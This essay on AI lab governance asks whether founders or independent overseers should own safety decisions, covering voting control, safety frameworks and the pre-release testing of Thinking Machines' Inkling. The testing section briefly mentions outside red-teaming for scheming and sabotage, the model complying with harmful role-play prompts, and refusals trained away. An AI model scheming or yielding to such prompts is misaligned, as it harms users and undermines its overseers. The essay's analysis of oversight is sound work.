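# Who should be responsible for safety in a young AI company: founders or independent overseers?

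## What does safety responsibility mean in a young AI company?

A company that trains advanced AI models has to decide how much danger to accept from them. If a model begins to show skill at cyberattacks, for example, the company must decide whether to keep training it, whether to sell it, and whom to tell. In a large firm, executives, lawyers, auditors and a board review these decisions, but in a young one, two or three founders often make them while also directing the research, raising the money and controlling the board. A young, or early-stage, company is one in its first years, with few staff and little revenue, though it may already have large funds and a great deal of computing power.

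Legal scholars disagree about whether outsiders should share that authority. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that mission-minded outsiders, even with formal control, have the leverage or expertise to counterbalance founders and investors. The two positions are hard to compare when safety is treated as a single responsibility, because the same person may be suited to only some parts of it.

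### Six jobs and four kinds of power

Safety responsibility in a young AI company includes setting capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help a person with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Other duties are testing models against these thresholds and deciding whether to release them, inside the company as well as to the public. The company also has to handle incidents such as the theft of a model, hear concerns from staff who think it is breaking its own rules, and report to governments, customers and the public.

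Companies fill these jobs in different ways. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At OpenAI, the chief executive or their designee makes the final release decision. Cohere's chief executive delegates it to the chief scientist, while at Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, staff could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But that officer's main duty was to make the policy work, so complaints about how it was run would have gone to the person running it.

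Different people may also hold different powers over each job. One person does the work. Another may be the safety owner, the named person who must make sure the work happens. A third may have the power to stop, which is the right to block or delay training or release. Someone also has the power to remove, which is the right to dismiss the chief executive or replace directors.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The advisory group does much of the hard thinking, but leadership can overrule it. (The details may change: in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

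The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice divides responsibility in a similar way. The Code, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories name executives to be responsible for the risks, someone to monitor how those executives manage them, someone to give assurance that the process is adequate, and a board committee or independent body to oversee it all.

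In a founder-led company with fifty staff, the six jobs might fall out like this:

| Job | Does the work | Answers for it | Can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Researchers, perhaps with outside specialists | Founder as chief executive | The board, if changes need its approval |
| Testing models | Engineers | Head of research | The founder, who can cut testing short |
| Release decision | Founder | Founder | The board, if it hears in time |
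| Handling incidents | Engineers and security staff | Head of engineering | The founder, who can call off the response |
| Hearing staff concerns | A manager or company lawyer | Founder | The founder, who can drop the complaint |
| Reporting outside | Legal or policy staff | Founder | The founder, who can hold the report back |

Whether the power to stop something makes these jobs safer depends on what can be stopped. A director may protect the public by blocking a release, but a founder who can block a test, a complaint or a report can keep bad news from reaching that director.

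Whatever the job, the power to remove the person doing it belongs first to the board and ultimately to whoever elects the directors.

### How founders hold control

A board of directors is the small group that oversees a company on behalf of its shareholders. Fan and Nguyen describe how, in venture-backed start-ups, the board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets and pay, and advises on large decisions such as a sale. It does not normally run the research.

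Founders usually start with every board seat, and each venture capital firm that leads a major funding round then tends to gain one. According to Weiss, founders and investors usually come to appoint equal numbers of directors, often with a tie-breaking director between them, and investors may hold the majority in later years. While founders still hold a majority, it can be decisive. FairX, a start-up that ran a futures exchange, had three directors, two of them co-founders. The investor Hyde Park Venture Partners had appointed the third, who opposed a sale to the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The co-founders outvoted him, and Coinbase paid almost $280 million. Hyde Park owned about 15% of the shares and could not block the deal.

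Founders also lose votes as the company issues new shares to investors. Supervoting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, slow that loss a great deal. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 20 of them, with ten votes each, and everyone else owns 80, with one vote each:

- Founder: 20 × 10 = 200 votes
- Everyone else: 80 × 1 = 80 votes
- Founder's part of the total: 200 / 280, or 71%

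With ordinary shares, the same founder would have 20% of the votes. More generally, a founder who owns a fraction s of the company, in shares with k votes each, holds ks / (ks + 1 − s) of the votes. This is more than half when s is greater than 1 / (k + 1), so a founder with ten-vote shares needs about 9.1% of the company to win any simple majority vote of all shareholders. If the company in the example doubled its share count by selling 100 ordinary shares to new investors, the founder would own 10% of the company but still have 200 of 380 votes, or 53%.

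Founder control is the founders' legal power to decide board or shareholder votes, whatever share of the company they own. Outsiders can easily miss it because press reports about funding rounds tend to give the stake an investor bought but not the votes attached to it.

Investors have two main defences. They can bargain for the right to appoint a director, so that the founder's votes do not decide that seat, and for consent rights, which are contract terms that require their agreement before the company takes certain steps, such as a new financing round or a sale. These defences limit a founder quite sharply in financial matters, but they give nobody a veto over a training run or a model release unless the contract names it. A consent right by itself only lets an investor block a decision, not order a safety test or dismiss the chief executive.

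Formal rights are also only one source of control. Weiss points to informal control through things the company depends on, such as capital, computing power and knowledge. A founder also has some informal control if the researchers would leave with them, though this does not appear in the share register.

Two other arrangements often come up in arguments about AI companies, and neither changes who elects the board. One is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. This gives directors a stronger legal basis for choosing safety over profit. Weiss thinks the gain is small, because directors of ordinary Delaware corporations already have wide discretion to weigh safety if they can plausibly tie it to long-term value,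 and courts rarely second-guess them. A founder with 71% of the votes can elect the same directors under either form.

The other is the safety framework, a company's written policy on testing for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them. Of the twelve that METR compared, nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment plans, and eight set conditions for halting development. Some companies now publish more than one. OpenAI (2026), for example, added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European rules.

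A framework binds its makers only to the extent that they cannot rewrite it at will, so the power to amend it matters about as much as the power to release a model. In the versions that METR examined, Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy. OpenAI handled changes to its framework through the same process as its other safety decisions, with the chief executive or a delegate making the final decision. If one person can both release a model and change the threshold it has just crossed, the threshold is closer to a statement of intent than a binding limit.

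### Degrees of independence

Independent oversight is the review of safety decisions by people who do not report to the decision-makers or depend on them for pay or position. Hardly anyone near a young company fully meets this definition, though some come closer than others.

An employee outside the project is only partly independent. She has no stake in the model shipping on time, but the founder still sets her salary and can dismiss her. Larger companies reduce this problem with internal audit, a team that checks how the company manages risk and reports directly to the board, as *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that such a team could examine the company's governance as well as its models. Young companies seldom have one, and even medium-sized research labs usually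 did not, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022).

An investor director is harder for a founder to remove, at least where the investor has a contractual right to the seat. But this director is not independent of the outcome, because the investor gains along with the founder if a release raises the company's value.

An outside director without equity has no such stake, but whoever holds most of the votes can normally decline to re-elect that director. In the company with the 71% founder, even a distinguished outsider with no shares and no consulting fees keeps the seat only as long as the founder is content, unless the charter or a contract gives the appointment to someone else. Weiss makes a related point about tie-breaking directors, whom founders and investors can remove at will. Their job is to settle disputes among shareholders, and it does not include representing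 the public's interests.

A contracted reviewer, such as an outside firm that tests a model before release, works for its own management, but the AI company decides what the reviewer may see and whether to hire it again. The EU code requires an "independent external" party to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and to reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. A small testing firm that earns most of its income from one lab would struggle to meet this definition.

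A regulator is furthest from the company. The company does not appoint it or pay its staff, and the regulator can sometimes compel answers. But it can act only within its legal powers, and much of what it knows comes from the company.

That last difficulty grows along the whole range. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, yet it has less information than the executives it oversees. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* treats this gap as a principal-agent problem, because the board relies on those executives for the facts it needs to judge them. According to Weiss, a safety decision can go wrong because the decision-maker has a conflict of interest or because they fail to see the problem. Putting decision-makers at a greater distance from the company helps with conflicts of interest but, other things equal, makes them more likely to miss problems.

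### Why "small" is ambiguous

Most start-ups can reasonably leave all this until they have grown enough to add directors and auditors, since a small company can do only small harm. That reasoning fails for some AI companies, because what a model can do depends far more on computing power, data and research skill than on the company's headcount or revenue. A company can buy computing power with investors' money long before it has customers.

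Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. By Weiss's account, it had roughly 40 staff when it had raised funding rounds of $124 million and $580 million, compared with medians of $11 million and $23 million at those stages. Together, the two rounds were about nine times the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4, which an estimate cited by Fan and Nguyen puts at $78 million. A company with fifty staff and no revenue may therefore train a model as dangerous as a large company's. If a tenth of its staff work on safety, five people have to do six jobs and also check each other's work.

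The EU's AI Act partly reflects this, since it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the size of the developer. Computing power is also a rough guide. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's threshold within a few years, many of them much less advanced than the leading models.

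The recitals of the EU code call for scrutiny proportionate to the risk and for simplified ways for small firms, including start-ups, to comply. These principles agree for a small company with a weak model but conflict for a small company with a strong one, as the code's division of responsibilities shows. Ordinarily, the executives who run research or product own the risk, which would suit a founder who leads the research, while the executive who monitors that risk must not also run research or product. The code does not require this separation for small and medium-sized firms. It also lets a single director take on the oversight, and it does not appear to bar a co-founder from being that director.

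So a company could follow the simplified version and still have founders in every important position. Which of the six jobs can a founder safely hold, and which need someone the founder cannot overrule or dismiss?

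## How do young AI labs arrange control and safety today?

Since 2024, several well-known researchers have left large AI companies to start their own labs, with heavy backing from investors. The press calls these start-ups neolabs. They put long-term research and new models ahead of early profit, so a neolab can have hundreds of millions of dollars, a few dozen staff and no customers.

The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with $23 billion between them, though a few labs hold much of the money (Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, October 2026). Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. Outsiders who want to know how one of these labs handles safety will therefore often have no product to test.

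The figures below come from Singh, from a January 2026 report in Mint, and from UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. The figures for the last four labs each cover a single funding round.

| Lab | Reported funding | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | $8 billion | A safe AI system that surpasses human abilities |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2 billion | AI that extends human will and judgement |
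| Reflection AI | $2 billion | An open-source model |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | AI that solves problems in machine learning, science and engineering |
| Humans& | $480 million | AI that helps people collaborate |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | Training models with less data |

Flapping Airplanes had 11 employees when it raised its money, including an 18-year-old high-school student. Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean co-founded after leaving Google in 2026, has 43. It says it has run more than 5,000 automated cycles in which AI agents worked on improving its models and infrastructure, or over a hundred cycles for each person who might have to review them.

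### A founder who can outvote the board

More is publicly known about who controls Thinking Machines than about who controls the other labs, mostly because of a leak. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, co-founded the company and runs it. In 2025 The Information described documents that potential investors had received during a $2 billion funding round. The terms in those documents gave Murati a board vote equal to all the other directors' votes plus one.

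If the other directors have one vote each, Murati has one more vote than all of them combined. With four other directors she would have five of nine votes, or 56%, and with nine she would have ten of nineteen, or 53%. Her share approaches half as the board grows but always stays above it, so adding directors can't end her majority. At FairX, where two co-founders held two of three seats, one more hostile director would have been enough to end theirs.

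Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, describes the arrangement as essentially a full veto over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer or firing executives. On the reported numbers, Murati could also push decisions through. If a model release came to the board, she could approve it even if every other director objected. She could also outvote them if they wanted a new chief executive, unless the company's rules bar her from voting on her own job.

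Shareholders could in principle replace the board, but Fortune (2025) relayed a report that the founding team would hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard ones. By the formula given earlier, holders of such shares win any simple majority vote if they own more than 1/101 of the company, or just under 1%. The team holds this power collectively, so the founders must vote together to use it. Three of them have since left, according to Mint: Andrew Tulloch for Meta, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz for OpenAI. It is unclear what happened to their votes.

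Okike, an investor quoted by Fortune, called Murati's vote "quite rare" and doubted that it would spread, because investors would not agree to it. He argued that a board exists to govern major corporate decisions and cannot do so if one founder wins every vote. He had in mind decisions such as when to sell the company, but the argument also applies to safety. The other directors can still ask questions, put objections on record and resign in protest. These are real checks on a founder who is willing to be talked out of a mistake, but they are much weaker once she has made up her mind.

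Thinking Machines probably adopted these terms. Data Phoenix, citing the Financial Times and The Information, describes the vote as part of the company's funding structure, and so does Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*. But these press accounts rely on the same few reports, and none of them quotes the company's charter. Thinking Machines declined to comment to Fortune.

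The vote was probably in place in 2025, but it is unclear whether it still is, since investors in a new round often renegotiate such terms. In November 2026 Thinking Machines was close to raising another $5 billion at a valuation of $40 billion, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026), a Russian article that relies on Business Insider. The article doesn't mention voting terms.

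Thinking Machines is also a public benefit corporation, as eWeek reports, and so is Discovery Loop. If the reported vote is in place, a single director would decide how Thinking Machines weighs its public purpose against profit.

SSI is also founder-led, though much less is known about its voting control. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Gross has since gone to Meta, according to Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*. The founders said their business model was "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". But Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, pointed out at the time that they did not explain how they would earn a return for investors or whether they had capped it.

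That promise is hard to assess without knowing who elects SSI's directors and what its investors can block. In August 2026 Globes reported an estimate, without saying whose, that some investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The founders had said the company was insulated from this kind of pressure, though being pressed to launch a product does not necessarily mean being pressed to skip a safety test.

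Mint's report gives amounts and valuations for Reflection AI and Humans& but says nothing about votes. Either lab may have strong independent directors.

### Written policies and named safety owners

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of AI developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve that had done so by December 2025. Most are large or very well-funded companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. An exception is Magic, a small start-up that develops AI for writing software, which published its *AGI Readiness Policy* in 2024.

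None of the six labs in the table above appears on METR's list. For some of them there is an innocent explanation: SSI did not exist at the time of the summit, and Humans& raised its $480 million after the date of the list. Youth is not the whole story, however. Six organisations that signed in Seoul, among them the start-ups Mistral AI and Inflection AI, had still not published a framework by then. (METR also offers a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier.)

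Outside graders gave Magic's policy a low mark. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave Magic 11% overall, compared with a median of 18%. Magic got 10% for governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. On the study's scale, 10% on a single criterion means that the framework barely acknowledges it. But Naver and Cohere, both larger companies, scored lower overall, at 10% and 8%.

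One of the criteria is having a dedicated executive risk officer, a role close to that of a safety owner. The median score on it was zero. Only Anthropic's framework described such a position in detail, while those of G42, an Emirati technology company, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned something similar. Magic, the one small start-up here with a published policy, was not among them, so it does not clearly name a senior person responsible for risk.

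Thinking Machines describes its published account of its safety approach, *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, as a high-level framework, not a complete standard for releases. The company plans a fuller standard that will cover its tests, the criteria for giving people access to a model, and the conditions under which it would stop. The account explains at length how the company reached its first release decision, but identifies who made it only as the "we" in "we concluded." The company has a safety team and was hiring for it. It may well have put a specific person in charge, but a customer or regulator could not tell from this document whom to hold responsible.

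SSI has disclosed less. According to *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, SSI's website for a long time held only a short mission statement and a link for job applicants, and the company published no research in two years. This secrecy may be a sensible way to keep dangerous methods out of other people's hands, and SSI may have strict internal rules. But outsiders can examine Magic's safety policy and find it weak, while they have hardly anything to examine at SSI, even though it exists for the sake of safety.

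### What outsiders could check before a release

Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, giving a rare look at how a young lab tests for danger. The company published the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can now download, run and alter Inkling. The company cannot recall those copies, so it had to find any serious danger before the release.

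The company tested its model, Inkling, in three ways. Its staff tried requests related to weapons, cyberattacks and other misuse, including harmful prompts in 17 languages. It then gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, the company trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and measured what they could do.

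This third test matters a great deal for an open model because users can train its refusals away. Inkling scored 78.0% on FORTRESS, a set of adversarial prompts, ahead of the five other open-weight models in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), but a good score for refusing bad requests means little once those refusals are gone. The altered versions were closer to what a determined attacker would have, and the company says they provided no new help with weapons or cyberattacks.

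The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. But it noted as a weakness that the model sometimes complies with role-play and indirectly worded prompts about harmful topics.

This testing provided some independent oversight, because the testers were outsiders with relevant skills who saw the model before the public did. However, Thinking Machines summarises their findings in its own words, and its account does not mention any right for a tester to delay the release. The company also published little detail. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American labs, and saw almost nothing of interest in the accompanying document about training data.

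Thinking Machines mainly assessed whether Inkling was more dangerous than existing open models. This comparison is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one. But if every lab relies on it, the riskiest open model available sets the standard for all the others. Stelling and colleagues raise a similar concern about companies that measure risk relative to competitors.

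The comparison will also stop being useful once a lab's own model is the most capable one available. Thinking Machines acknowledges that its approach will have to change as it nears that point, and Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company is already training more powerful successors. Thinking Machines has not yet published its conditions for stopping, which will matter more for those models than they did for Inkling.

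SSI's first model was still only rumoured in late August 2026. Gavin Baker, an SSI investor, said the company would launch it within days, but Singh's article two months later did not mention a release. Around the same time, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, announced that he had early access to an important new model. He did not name it, but 机器之心 thought it probably came from SSI, since a16z is one of SSI's backers. If so, one of the first outsiders to try the model was a partner at a firm that would profit from its success.

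According to the same rumours, the model can update its own weights while people use it. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways. Testing such a model before release would assess only its initial state, so someone would have to keep testing it afterwards and have the authority to withdraw it.

### Two attempts to grade safety arrangements

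The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies twice a year. For the summer edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Not every expert graded every area, and each could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

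Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−. DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI failed.

The index included none of the neolabs discussed above, because it concentrates on companies that have deployed the most capable models. That is a sensible way to choose nine companies, but a lab could train a dangerous model and use it only internally without qualifying for a grade.

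The three companies that failed are also the youngest of the nine, all founded in 2023, but the grades don't show how much their age had to do with it. Anthropic, the fourth youngest, came first. None of the three answered the survey, which counted against them twice, because they lost a chance to supply evidence and taking part is itself an indicator. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which measures agreement with a policy as much as it measures careful work. The three might well have failed even without these disadvantages.

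Older and larger labs do not appear to have settled who can overrule their executives on safety, either. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also reports no clear answer on which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, scored only what each framework commits a company to do. They took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earned more than a phrase such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%.

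Independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for internal audit, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto.

A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance. The median score for governance was only 20%, and governance had the largest gap between ordinary and best practice. A young lab could close much of that gap on paper, without solving any new scientific problem, by copying clauses that other companies have already written, but finding independent people to carry them out would be harder.

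The two assessments are not fully independent. SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute its indicators and underlying evidence on safety frameworks, though the institute's reviewers did their own grading. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third in the study with 24%. The study discloses this, but G42's exact position probably deserves little weight.

Both assessments measure documents and practices rather than harm avoided. The index includes reported incidents and safety test results, but a company may have a clean record because its safeguards worked or because its model was too weak to do much damage. A framework can also score well even if its capability threshold is too high to flag any dangerous model.

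A company can also break its own rules. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results. The framework still scored 16%. Thinking Machines published a model card for Inkling and brought in four outside testers, but it had published no framework for the study to score.

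## Does safety work better when a founder is personally responsible?

If a company publicly named a founder as responsible for safety, outsiders would know whom to hold accountable when its model does harm. They can't tell this from what Thinking Machines and SSI have published. Supporters of founder responsibility usually argue that the founder would also do the job better than anyone else. They cite the founder's authority and knowledge of the model, the value of having one accountable person, and the drawbacks of the alternatives.

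Much of the evidence comes from two leaders outside AI: Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the US nuclear navy, and Paul O'Neill, who ran the aluminium producer Alcoa from 1987 to 1999. O'Neill took over an existing company. Rickover was closer to a founder because he built his programme from the start, but he was a naval officer and did not own it. Both men worked under outside supervision. Rickover answered to the Secretary of the Navy and Congress, and federal workplace safety law covered Alcoa's American plants. Their records are evidence of what a powerful, committed leader can do, but only indirect evidence about founders who control their own companies.

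### Authority over staff, money and computing power

The argument from authority goes like this:

1. Making a model safer often takes several resources at once. If testers find that a model can carry out cyberattacks, the company may have to pause a training run, move engineers to the problem, spend computing power on new tests and tell investors that the launch will be late.
2. In a young company, only the founder can order all of this.
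3. Any other safety owner has to ask for these resources, and the founder may refuse.

So the founder should be the safety owner.

O'Neill shows what such authority can achieve. When he arrived at Alcoa, the safety director told him that the company's injury rates were below the industry average, and O'Neill replied that the goal was zero. ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001) reports that he then expected supervisors to fix hazards the same day, without waiting for next year's budget, and required the heads of 26 business units to phone him personally whenever an injury cost a worker a day's work. He also gave workers his home number in case their managers left a hazard in place. A safety director could have proposed any of these measures, but probably could not have made 26 vice presidents comply.

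In 1987 Alcoa had 1.86 lost-workday cases per 100 workers. EHS Today's *NSC 2013 O'Neill Exemplifies Safety Leadership* (2013) puts the rate at 0.23 by the end of O'Neill's tenure, a fall of 88%. ISHN reports a rate of 0.14 for February 2001, shortly after he left.

Injuries were falling elsewhere too, but more slowly. The national rate, which counts all reported injuries and illnesses, fell 31%, from a peak of 8.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1992 (*Occupational Injury and Illness Rates*, 1998) to 6.1 in 2000 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Rate of on-the-job injuries and illnesses at record low*, 2001). Alcoa's rate is measured differently, so the comparison is rough, but the national trend alone probably doesn't explain Alcoa's improvement.

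It is harder to say how much of the rest O'Neill caused. Alcoa was already safe by the standards of the day. Occupational Health & Safety's *'Zero is the Right Answer,' O'Neill Declares* (2013) gives its 1987 rate as 1.86, against a US average of 5.0. Other well-run companies also made large gains. The Conference Board (2003), a business research group, surveyed leading American firms and found that lost-time cases fell by more than 40% on average between 1999 and 2002. It also concluded that management practices were not enough without workers' involvement. Alcoa's rate kept falling long after O'Neill left, reaching 0.082 by September 2013. He seems to have built a system that worked without him, which is to his credit but weakens the idea that safety depends on one irreplaceable person.

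The main problem with the argument from authority is that a founder who can move five engineers onto safety in an afternoon can move them off it just as fast. The argument depends on the founder wanting a safer company, much as O'Neill wanted fewer injuries.

A defender of founder responsibility can reply that making someone with less power responsible for safety doesn't remove this danger, because the founder still controls the engineers. Making the founder responsible at least attaches a duty to the power they already have. I think this reply succeeds, but the duty only protects the public if somebody notices when the founder moves resources away from safety.

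O'Neill and everyone else could tell from Alcoa's injury rate whether he was failing. A young AI company has no comparable measure. Even for ordinary injuries, a ten-person firm with Alcoa's 1987 rate would record about one case every five years, far too few to learn from. The severe harms that safety frameworks address are rarer still, so a founder could neglect them for years without one occurring.

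### Knowledge of the model

Someone deciding whether a model is safe needs to know how it was trained, which tests it did badly on and what worries the engineers. In a lab with a few dozen staff, founders who direct the research know much of this first-hand, while an outside director may learn it from a briefing the founders wrote. If the decision should go to whoever understands the model best, it should go to the founders.

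Rickover ran his programme on a similar principle. In a 1982 speech, *Doing a Job*, he said that he spent about 99% of his time on what others might call petty details. About forty key people reported directly to him. He also required ships' commanders and his representatives at factories to tell him about problems directly and in plain English. The founder of a lab with forty staff could hear from every employee the same way.

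But someone who knows how a model was built may not know what harm it can do. An expert in machine learning may be unable to tell whether an answer about a virus comes from a textbook or would help someone make a weapon. Thinking Machines used outside testers for Inkling, although its own researchers had built the model.

Direct reporting also fails if people are afraid to report. Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* describes a leadership style that was successful but demeaning to subordinates, and notes that people who did not quickly accept Rickover's authority were likely to lose their jobs. An engineer whose salary and shares depend on a founder may likewise keep her doubts to herself. Even a founder who hears every concern may not want to believe it. Rickover warned that managers who have put years into a project become possessive of it and hope for the best despite the evidence.

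Supporters of founder responsibility can reply that outside experts need the founders just as much. A biologist can judge a dangerous answer but may not know whether a little more training would make the model much better at giving it. This is a good reason to have founders explain the model and help design its tests, but it doesn't make them the only people fit to judge the results.

The founders' advantage may also shrink as AI does more of the research. Discovery Loop's founders can't have closely followed most of its thousands of automated research cycles.

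### One person who answers

When several people share a duty, each can assume that another has done it, and each can blame the others after a failure. Someone who knows that they alone will be blamed has a stronger reason to check. In a young company, the founder is the obvious person to hold responsible, because their job covers all of its work.

Rickover reached this view before the Second World War, when he took over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships. Different men were in charge of design, production, maintenance and money. Design problems turned up in production, and production errors in maintenance. He reorganised the section to make one man responsible for each area of equipment, from design to contracting. The American Nuclear Society's *Caught in the Leadership Paradox* quotes his 1961 testimony to Congress that responsibility can only reside in a single individual.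 In a 1979 article, he argued that shared responsibility means that no one is responsible.

These are a successful manager's opinions about his own methods. Britain has since tried the idea on a whole industry.

### The UK Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with a regime that applied to banks from 2016 and later to insurers and most other financial firms. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes the regime as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

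Each top decision-maker at a bank, such as the chief executive or head of finance, holds a defined function, with duties set out in a written statement. A map shows how the firm divides responsibilities among its managers. The firm must assign certain duties to named senior managers, including responsibility for how well its whistleblowing arrangements work. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the business they answer for. Before they start, they need approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, or from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), or both.

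The regime covers firms as small as credit unions, and one person may hold several functions if the regulators approve. A small firm can therefore give one executive many duties, as long as every required duty is assigned to a named person.

The most detailed assessment is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). In its survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of the 1,500 institutions the PRA regulates. That doesn't seem a serious flaw, since a balanced sample of that size can represent the industry reasonably well. A bigger problem is that banks have little to gain from telling their regulator that a rule has failed, and the PRA itself urged caution for a similar reason.

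The other evidence is mixed:

- **Staff opinion:** The Banking Standards Board, an independent body, asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. Agreement rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. But the survey covered a widening group of employees, and there was no comparison group outside the regime.
- **Pay:** Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported cutting someone's variable pay after nearly 400 risk events. The PRA could not confirm that the regime had added to these cuts, because its pay rules were older.
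- **Enforcement:** By September 2020 the FCA had opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine, according to MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). This could mean that the threat was weak or that managers had become more careful.

The regime probably made it clearer who was responsible for what, and about 70% of the PRA's supervisors said it helped them hold individuals to account. But none of this evidence shows that banks failed less often or harmed fewer customers. The authorities have since kept the regime but trimmed it. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) reduced what the regulator considered unnecessary burdens, including in the rules on responsibility maps and on the duties firms must assign.

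A British banker answers to a regulator that can refuse approval, investigate and fine. Rickover also had someone to answer to. In January 1982, he told Congress that the Secretary of the Navy had said he wanted Rickover out within three to six months. But an AI company founder with most of the votes can publicly accept full responsibility for safety while nobody inside the company has the power to hold the founder to it.

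Courts, customers and governments may still hold the founder to account, and naming the founder as responsible makes this easier. But most of these consequences come after the harm, which is too late if a model has helped someone carry out a serious attack. Naming the founder also has a modest but more immediate benefit. Staff know whose job safety is, so fewer tasks are missed because two people each assumed the other would do them.

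### The cost of a separate reviewer

Suppose a company has ten people, two of whom do safety research. If one of them becomes a full-time reviewer, the company loses half its safety research and gains little independence, since the reviewer still reports to the founder. Hiring an eleventh person as the reviewer would avoid that loss, but few people can evaluate an advanced model. The company might also learn more if the new hire did safety research instead. A founder could reasonably conclude that a separate safety function would make the company less safe.

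This calculation assumes that review takes a full-time employee. An outside director or a contracted testing firm might need only a few days for each model, and many young AI labs can afford them. One percent of Flapping Airplanes' funding round is $1.8 million.

Hiring outsiders still takes some staff time, since somebody has to give them access and answer their questions. If each review took both safety researchers a full week and the company released four models a year, they would lose eight person-weeks out of 104, or about 8% of their time, compared with 50% in the first case. The demand on staff time is therefore a strong argument against a separate department but a fairly weak one against occasional outside review.

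British regulators faced the same complaint from smaller firms, which were less convinced than large ones that the Senior Managers Regime was proportionate. The PRA's evaluation proposed exploring whether these firms could submit documents less often, but it did not propose letting them choose senior managers without regulatory approval.

### Ownership or freedom from review?

People can easily move from arguing that the founder should own safety to arguing that nobody should second-guess the founder. One way to test that step is to ask how much of each argument for founder responsibility would still hold if an independent person could examine the founder's decisions.

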